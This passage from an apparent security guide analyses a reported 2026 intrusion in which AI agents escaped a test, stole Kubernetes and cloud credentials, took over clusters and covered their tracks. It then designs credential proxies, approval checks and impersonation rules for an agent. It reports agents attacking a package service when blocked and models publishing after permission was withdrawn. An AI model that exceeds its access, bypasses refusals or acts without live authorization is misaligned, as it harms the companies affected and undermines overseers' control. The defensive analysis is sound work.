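The storage driver's tokens expired during the attack, which is the clearest evidence that expiry achieves little once an attacker no longer relies on the token. The agents had used one of them by 19:53 on Saturday. If it lasted 24 hours, it expired by the same time on Sunday, but the agents continued for another 18 hours with other credentials.

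A short lifetime might have helped more with the broker's credential. The agents finished reading Secrets at 21:32 and used the credential 71 minutes later. A copy valid for only an hour would have expired by then. But the agents could have read the Secret again for a fresh copy, or acted sooner.

Revocation would have had to start with the node. Deleting the storage driver's pods would have invalidated the tokens bound to them, but Kubernetes would have started new pods, and the agents could have requested tokens for those.

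An admission policy against privileged pods might not have stopped the second step, because storage drivers often need such pods. If the policy had exempted the driver's whole namespace, the agents could have created their pod there. Ordinary pods would also have given them a way to reach other service accounts and Secrets, so removing the cluster-wide permission to create pods is the stronger measure, provided the driver can work without it.

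Separate broker credentials help only if a company also stores them separately. If Hugging Face had created one for each cluster but stored them all in the object with the 136 keys, the agents would have copied them all at once.

The attack is also evidence for narrow permissions. Delinea reports that the node's cloud role blocked every attempt to change cloud resources, and that 84 operations against the credential store and cluster keys failed for lack of permission. The agents had marked their destructive cloud requests as dry runs, so the cloud refusals blocked tests of what was possible more than actual destruction. The agents also gained write access to some internal code repositories, but rules on what the build system may execute stopped them from using it to change the company's software. Delinea sells credential-management products and has an interest in this argument, but the refusals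 come from Hugging Face's own account.

### How many actions fit into a token's lifetime

Hugging Face counted the agents' actions mainly from logs recovered from their base outside the company. It matched the log entries to shell commands and to answers submitted to the test, then compared them with its own records. In the extracts skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the recovered actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, almost 108 hours. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days of that period.

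The published total is about 17,600 actions, in roughly 6,280 groups. The replay page for Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* gives the exact figure as 17,613, which equals the sum of the daily counts that noze reports:

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping from the test and setting up a base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for a way in |
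| 11 July | 7,677 | Taking over nodes and clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using the stolen credentials |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, securing access and covering tracks |

Dividing the counts by the hours they cover gives a rough idea of what a token's lifetime allows:

| Rate used | In 10 minutes | In 1 hour | In 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quietest full day, 10 July | 8 | 47 | 1,135 |
| Average of the whole campaign | 27 | 163 | 3,920 |
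| Busiest day, 11 July | 53 | 320 | 7,677 |

Even a ten-minute token would allow about 53 actions at the busiest rate, and creating the privileged pod took only one. A 24-hour token gives an attacker 144 times as long to find the right request.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular ten minutes. Most actions achieved nothing, and many took place outside Hugging Face, where no Kubernetes token was involved. Delinea counts 271 actions in the phases when the agents were moving through the company's internal systems. That is fewer than one every ten minutes over two and a half days, yet the agents took over two clusters within one second.

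The rate also combines the work of many agents. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI and found that roughly 700 agents had coordinated with one another, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). If those agents produced all the recovered actions in equal shares, each took about 25 in four and a half days. A single agent can work much faster than that average. The agent in "shop", for example, might run forty commands in fifteen minutes.

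The count is also a minimum. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentions tens of thousands of automated actions but just over 17,000 recorded events.

### The alert that did not reach the on-call team

Several of Hugging Face's monitoring tools produced warnings about the attack, and an AI-based system combined them into a recognizable picture of an intrusion. By its own account, the company then "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality and trigger the on-call team". This contradicts noze's explanation that the delay came from missing correlation between the warnings.

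There were earlier signs too. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that, over several days, defences blocked numerous attempts to make Hugging Face's servers fetch forbidden addresses, and that nobody reacted. A long series of blocked attempts means that somebody is still trying, which is easy to miss when each block is treated as a success.

Hugging Face hasn't said how long the missed alert delayed its response. The agents were administrators by 22:43 on Saturday, and the last recovered action came 39 and a half hours later, on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut the agents' network access. In the exposure formula, detection was slow enough that the TTL and the API server's ten-second cache made little difference to the outcome.

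trackr.live suggests an alert for one of the queries the agents made. After obtaining the storage driver's tokens, they asked the API server what those accounts were allowed to do. Some legitimate software asks the same question regularly, so a team first has to learn which accounts normally do so. A storage driver that lists its own permissions and then creates a privileged pod or reads Secrets deserves a call to an engineer even on a Saturday night.

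### What Hugging Face repaired

Hugging Face closed the two flaws in its dataset processing and rebuilt the affected nodes. It also erased and rebuilt one core cluster as a precaution. Several repairs concern the credential steps directly:

- It blocked access to the metadata service from all pods, so code running in a pod can no longer pick up the node's cloud credentials there.
- It introduced stricter admission controls.
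- It shut down the access broker and began to rebuild it.
- It replaced the signing key and all other credentials that its infrastructure used, even in clusters the agents had never entered.
- It moved more programs to identities that the platform assigns to each workload, in place of stored keys.
- It announced tighter checks on where requests come from, and tools to detect tokens used from unexpected places.
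- It changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches an engineer within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face had good reason to replace every credential, despite the work involved. When several clusters share one permanent credential, an investigator can't easily rule out that a thief used it on any one of them. Separate, expiring credentials would have left a smaller set to investigate and replace.

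*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because they were involved in the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

### How far the case applies to an agent with a lease

The intrusion shows what can happen after any program in a pod starts to misbehave. It can't show whether a lease and a narrow role keep an authorized agent within its limits, because these agents broke in from outside and nobody had given them a credential for Hugging Face's clusters. Hugging Face writes that a capable human attacker could have exploited the same weaknesses, and that the agents differed mainly in how many paths they could try.

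The agents' conduct before the attack is more directly relevant to "shop". In Willison's timeline, an agent received a task in May that it couldn't complete because it had no internet access, so it attacked the package service. No outsider had manipulated it, and it wasn't mistaken about how the cluster worked. An agent in "shop" that gets a 403 from the database's namespace could likewise look for another credential instead of reporting the refusal.

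It is unclear how likely this is with an ordinary commercial agent. The agents in the attack included an experimental model, and OpenAI had disabled safeguards that customers' agents normally have. OpenAI says its production monitoring would have classified the behaviour as unsafe. That is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own product, and a team that runs a different model can't rely on this claim.

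The evidence comes from a single incident, reconstructed largely by the companies involved. *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, provides some outside confirmation. In it, a threat-intelligence team reports recovering 510 files that the agents had stored in two public repositories during the main escalation. The article covers less than nine hours of the attack. This evidence doesn't show how many other companies have the same combination of weaknesses, although RBAC Atlas's scan suggests that overly broad roles are common.

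For "shop", the most useful lesson is that the Role for "web-investigator" limits what the agent can do with its token, but not what it can do with the node's identity. If the model can run shell commands and the agent's pod can reach the metadata service, a manipulated agent could take the node's credentials and follow the same route through the storage driver. Before the agent gets its first lease, an administrator should block the pod's access to the metadata service and check what the service accounts of the other pods on its node are allowed to do.

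## Keeping the token away from the agent and checking each request

An agent that holds a token can make any request its role allows, in any order, until the token expires, and it can also leak the token. A team can reduce both risks by giving the token to a proxy, a separate program between the agent and the API server. The agent sends each proposed action to the proxy, which checks it, adds the token and forwards the request. The agent receives only the result.

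In Narasimha's reference architecture, tool servers behind a gateway hold the cluster credentials. Network rules let the agent's pod reach only the cluster's name service, the gateway and the model's provider, so the agent has no route to the API server. Without such rules, an agent that finds another credential can bypass the gateway.

### Restarting "web" in both designs

With a leased token, the agent restarts "web" like this:

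1. The agent runs `kubectl rollout restart deployment/web -n shop`.
2. `kubectl` fetches the token and sends a patch to the API server.
3. The API server checks the token, the Role and the restart-only policy, then saves the change.

With a proxy, the agent never writes the patch:

1. The agent sends the proposal `{"action": "restart", "deployment": "web"}`.
2. The proxy identifies the agent, for example from a service-account token whose audience is the proxy.
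3. The proxy checks its own rules, such as how long ago "web" last restarted.
4. The proxy writes the patch, puts the current time in `restartedAt`, adds its token for "web-investigator" and sends the request.
5. The API server makes the same checks as before.

Some proxies accept and inspect ordinary Kubernetes requests instead of offering a few named actions. This is riskier because the proxy has much more to interpret, including several patch formats that it must read exactly as the API server does. A mismatch in how programs read a URL caused the Kyverno flaw that Cohen described.

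| | The agent holds the token | The proxy holds the token |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | A copy works from anywhere that can reach the API server | A thief gets at most the agent's login to the proxy, and still faces its checks |
| Field values | An admission policy can limit them, for writes only | The proxy can set them for writes and filter the results of reads |
| Cut-off | About 10 seconds after someone deletes the account, but open streams continue | At the next request, and the proxy can close open streams |
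| Delay | None added | One more network hop, plus the checks |
| Failure | If the broker fails, the agent works until its token expires | If the proxy fails, the agent can do nothing in the cluster |

A proxy helps "shop" most by controlling what the agent can read. Neither RBAC nor an admission policy can limit the agent to the logs of "web", but a proxy can look up which Deployment a pod belongs to and refuse requests for the payment pod's log. It can also remove customers' addresses from a log before the model reads it, although the filter will miss some.

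A proxy can also limit how often an agent acts. An admission policy that enforces ten minutes between restarts relies on a timestamp that the caller can falsify. When the proxy supplies the timestamp instead, a manipulated agent can't get around the limit.

However, a proxy outage stops every agent at once, including their reads. A proxy crash can also leave it unclear whether a Deployment restart went through. For "web", the proxy can check by reading the Deployment and looking for the timestamp it had chosen.

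### The Sovereign Execution Broker

He and Yu's Sovereign Execution Broker, from June 2026, is a proxy of this kind. A separate system first examines the agent's proposal and signs the certificate that the broker later checks. For a restart of "web", the certificate might contain the following, with invented values and simplified names:

```json
{
  "id": "restart-0904",
  "contract": {
    "operation": "patch",
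    "target": "shop/deployments/web",
    "parameters": {"restartedAt": "2026-10-07T09:04:10Z"},
    "constraints": ["change no other field"],
    "risk_level": "low"
  },
  "evidence": "state of web at approval",
  "valid": ["09:04:00", "09:06:00"],
  "policy_version": 12,
  "revocation_epoch": 7,
  "nonce": "f3a91c07",
  "issuer": "assurance-boundary",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The broker verifies the signature and compares the agent's request with the contract. It checks that the certificate is within its time window and that the policy version and revocation epoch are current. The epoch is one number for the whole system, so raising it cancels every outstanding certificate, including those of agents that have done nothing wrong. The broker also compares the current state of "web" with the recorded evidence and refuses the request if the state has changed too much. Finally, it records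 the nonce, a single-use value, so that nobody can reuse the certificate.

The broker obtains a credential only after that. On AWS, Amazon's cloud, it can request one limited to a single operation on a single resource. In He and Yu's example, an agent needs to open port 443 in a firewall. The credential permits only adding rules to that firewall. AWS can't always limit it to one port, so the proxy checks the port and address range in the request.

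Kubernetes can't narrow a credential in this way, because a service-account token contains no permissions. The broker can choose only the account, audience and lifetime. Any further limits depend on the account's role and on a webhook, an external program that the API server consults during admission. The webhook rejects changes that lack annotations naming a valid certificate and its nonce. In "shop", the restart-only policy would reject those annotations, so an administrator would have to allow them. The webhook would also have to exempt the Kubernetes controllers that create the new pods.

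He and Yu wrote a prototype in about 4,200 lines of Go and ran it on AWS with a Kubernetes cluster. They sent 5,000 requests for each configuration, one at a time. The median times in milliseconds were:

| | Kubernetes change | AWS firewall change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request, without the broker | 12.5 | 85.0 |
| Comparing the current state | 12.1 | 85.3 |
| Obtaining the credential | 12.1 | 46.7 |
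| Recording the nonce | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Other checks and records | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Estimated total | 40.7 | 221.9 |

The broker therefore adds 28.2 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change. Even if it added that much to all forty requests in an investigation, the delay would be about 1.1 seconds, which is small compared with the model's inference time. But the totals are sums of separate measurements and exclude the system that decides whether to sign a certificate. If that system relies on a language model or a person, it will take far longer than the broker.

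The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its conclusion puts the AWS overhead at 195 milliseconds, while its tables give 136.9. There is a gap of about the same size at one point in the text, which gives the time to obtain an AWS credential as 105.2 milliseconds instead of 46.7. The Kubernetes times are also in doubt because of the 60-second tokens mentioned earlier.

In security tests, He and Yu sent the broker nine kinds of bad request or fault, such as a reused certificate or a request that didn't match its contract. The broker rejected all 1,000 cases of each kind. They also simulated 50 crashes, none of which led to a duplicate change. The broker checked for a new revocation epoch every five seconds, so after they raised the epoch, it took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2 seconds, to start rejecting old certificates.

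This shows that the prototype enforces its rules on the requests its developers anticipated. The tests didn't include a language model trying to bypass the broker. The claim that every change must pass through the broker rests on a proof sketch, which assumes that no agent has another credential and that the API server rejects changes from anyone but the broker. He and Yu promise to publish the code, which would let others check the measurements.

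### When approval ends just before the change

A proxy can make a correct check and still forward an unauthorized request. Suppose an engineer, Anna, approves a restart of "web" but withdraws her approval a few seconds later. If she withdraws it after the proxy has checked it but before the API server saves the patch, "web" restarts anyway.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes checking authorization in the same atomic step as the change. At that moment, a single justification must be complete and current. It includes a live approval, the facts the approval relied on, any steps that had to come first, an exact match with the requested change, and permission to use the chosen route.

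All of these parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose "web" is now at version 8. One live approval covers version 7, and another approval covers version 8 but Anna has withdrawn it. If a proxy checks separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval covers the current version, both checks pass, although no live approval covers version 8.

When one service stores the approvals and another makes the change, they can't easily check the approval and write the change in one step. The approval service therefore issues a short-lived reservation that is valid once, for one exact change. The service making the change uses up the reservation as it writes. If the approval is withdrawn after the reservation is issued, the reservation can still be used until it expires.

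To see whether agents notice such changes themselves, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and told them to act only while their approval and its conditions held. During the task, something they relied on changed. The agents received no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the current status. The table counts the runs in which an unprotected service let the agent finish without authorization:

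| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. The "no signal" column is partly unfair to the models, since their tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. The status column is more worrying, because most models could have checked but didn't. An operator who withdraws an approval should therefore tell the agent, but the service still has to enforce the withdrawal.

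In a second experiment, agents fixed bugs and published the result after someone had withdrawn permission to publish to production. When only the state of the code was checked, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published in all 12 runs, and the code passed its tests each time. With the full check, none of the 12 runs reached production. In 11 of them, the agent published instead to a test environment, which the instructions named as an approved alternative.

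The study also compared the reservation with an ordinary check just before the write. The ordinary check stopped requests whose approval had already ended, but it let through all 15 whose approval ended just after the check. The reservation stopped those 15 as well.

Santos-Grueiro didn't test Kubernetes, but a team could get a similar guarantee by storing the approval as an annotation on the Deployment itself. Kubernetes gives an object a new version number whenever it changes, and a patch that names an old version fails with a 409 error. If Anna removes the annotation after the proxy's check, the proxy's patch fails. The restart-only policy already prevents the agent from adding the annotation. But status updates also change the version number, so the proxy may have to reread the Deployment and try again several times while "web" is failing.

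The same paper examined 17 fixed flaws in three agent products, 13 of them in OpenClaw. In five cases, something changed after the approval. In the other twelve, the product did something other than what the user had approved, such as running a command with hidden arguments. This favours a proxy that writes the patch itself, because it then sends the same action it approved.

### Permissions that end with a subtask

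An agent may need a permission for only part of an investigation. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes Portico, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and removes such permissions early. A written contract lists what the agent may use from the start and what it may request later. When Portico grants a request, the agent gets a handle, a reference that works for one resource and one kind of action. When a trusted event, such as a passed test, ends the subtask, Portico removes the handle from the agent's tools and rejects any attempt to reuse it. The agent's own statement that it has finished is not a trusted event.

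The main experiment compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same points but never removed them. Both completed all ten runs. After the subtask had ended, Portico rejected all ten attempts to read a file again, while the other version allowed them. In a further test with six forbidden writes, Portico allowed none and the other version allowed all six. These results confirm that removal works, but they were to be expected because removal was the only difference between the two versions.

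Agents completed fewer runs under Portico in two comparisons. In a set of coding tasks that often required extra files, they completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 with a fixed list of permitted tools. On real software projects, they completed 31 of 42 runs, while agents that kept their permissions completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early, and some agents didn't ask for it again.

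Portico doesn't work with Kubernetes requests, but a proxy in "shop" could use the same idea. It could offer the restart only after the agent has read the logs of "web", and withdraw it after one use. RBAC can't enforce this order or limit. If "web" fails again, the agent has to ask an engineer for a second restart, which delays the repair if restarting would have helped.

### Acting with the requesting user's rights

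None of these checks covers whether the person who asked is allowed to see the result. In an earlier example, an employee without access to "shop" got an agent to read her the payment pod's log. A proxy can prevent this by impersonating the employee. It authenticates with its own credential and adds a header that names her. The API server checks whether the proxy may impersonate her, then evaluates the request with her rights instead of the proxy's. Since she may not read the log, the server returns a 403.

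The audit log records both the real caller and the impersonated user. detection.fyi's *Kubernetes API Request Impersonating Privileged Identity*, a copy of an Elastic alert rule, tells analysts to compare the two and suggests excluding approved callers to avoid false alarms. A team using a proxy should exclude only the expected combinations of proxy and impersonated user, because a thief with the proxy's credential would appear as an approved caller.

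Companies already use this design for people. Tailscale's *Configure Kubernetes RBAC for the API server proxy* describes a proxy that gets each user's name from the private network they are connected to. The proxy grants no permissions of its own, so each user's permissions come from RBAC. An agent on Anna's laptop would act as Anna in the cluster, with all her permissions.

That is a problem because engineers usually have more rights than an agent should. If Anna may edit every Deployment in "shop", a malicious log line could make the agent change "checkout" in her name. The restart-only policy wouldn't stop it, because the request now reaches the API server under Anna's username.

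The proxy can mark such requests with an extra header, and the policy can look for the mark. The proxy's impersonation right must also be narrow, since without limits it could act as a cluster administrator. These rules for a ClusterRole cover both points:

```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["users"]
  verbs: ["impersonate"]
  resourceNames: ["anna@example.com", "ben@example.com"]
- apiGroups: ["authentication.k8s.io"]
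  resources: ["userextras/agent"]
  verbs: ["impersonate"]
  resourceNames: ["web-investigator"]
```

The restart-only policy then needs this as its matching condition:

```
request.userInfo.username ==
  'system:serviceaccount:shop:web-investigator' ||
(has(request.userInfo.extra) && 'agent' in request.userInfo.extra)
```

If Anna gets her rights through a group, the proxy must also name that group and have permission to impersonate it. The proxy should never have permission to impersonate the administrator group `system:masters`.

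Constrained impersonation, the newer form, suits agents better because it limits the agent to actions that Anna may perform and that are also on a short list, such as reading pods and logs in "shop". It can't limit field values, so the admission policy is still necessary. The proxy must also not hold the older permission shown above for the same users, because that would give the agent those users' full rights again.

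The Kubernetes project plans to make constrained impersonation stable in version 1.38, so it should still be in beta in the current release, 1.37. A team can use it now but should test it again after each upgrade.

### A powerful proxy that can be wrong

The main objection to a proxy is that it only moves the danger. The proxy needs a credential at all times, and if it serves twenty agents, it needs the permissions of all twenty. It also has to allow or deny every request correctly, and an agent that can no longer steal a token may try to get the proxy to carry out a harmful action, which is the confused deputy problem again.

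Leasing the proxy's own tokens can address the first part of the objection. The proxy gets a twenty-minute token for "web-investigator" from Vault when an investigation starts, and it holds no token for "shop" when no investigation is open. Someone who copies its memory then finds little they can use in the cluster. The proxy's login to Vault is still valuable, because it can request a token for any agent the proxy serves. Running a separate proxy for each sensitive namespace limits which tokens a stolen login can request. Leases help less with impersonation, since even a short-lived token lets a thief act as any user on the proxy's list.

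Leases don't improve the proxy's decisions, but keeping the Role and the admission policy in place and giving the proxy no more access than they allow limits the harm from a wrong one. If the proxy then wrongly approves a new container image for "web", the API server still rejects it. With these limits, a proxy that serves only this agent can't do more harm through a wrong decision than the agent could have done with its own token. A proxy with administrator rights doesn't have this second check from the API server.

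Individually correct approvals can also add up to access nobody intended. An agent allowed to read one log to find a fault can read a hundred and assemble a list of customers, even though each request looks harmless. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and counts limits on such accumulation among the main unsolved problems. A proxy can at least set a crude limit, such as a maximum amount of log text for each investigation, because every response passes through it.

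For "shop", the choice depends mostly on what the payment pod logs. If the log contains nothing sensitive, a leased token with the restart-only policy is simpler and leaves one fewer program that could fail during an outage. If the log contains customers' data and the team can't move the payment service to another namespace, the proxy is worth the extra work.
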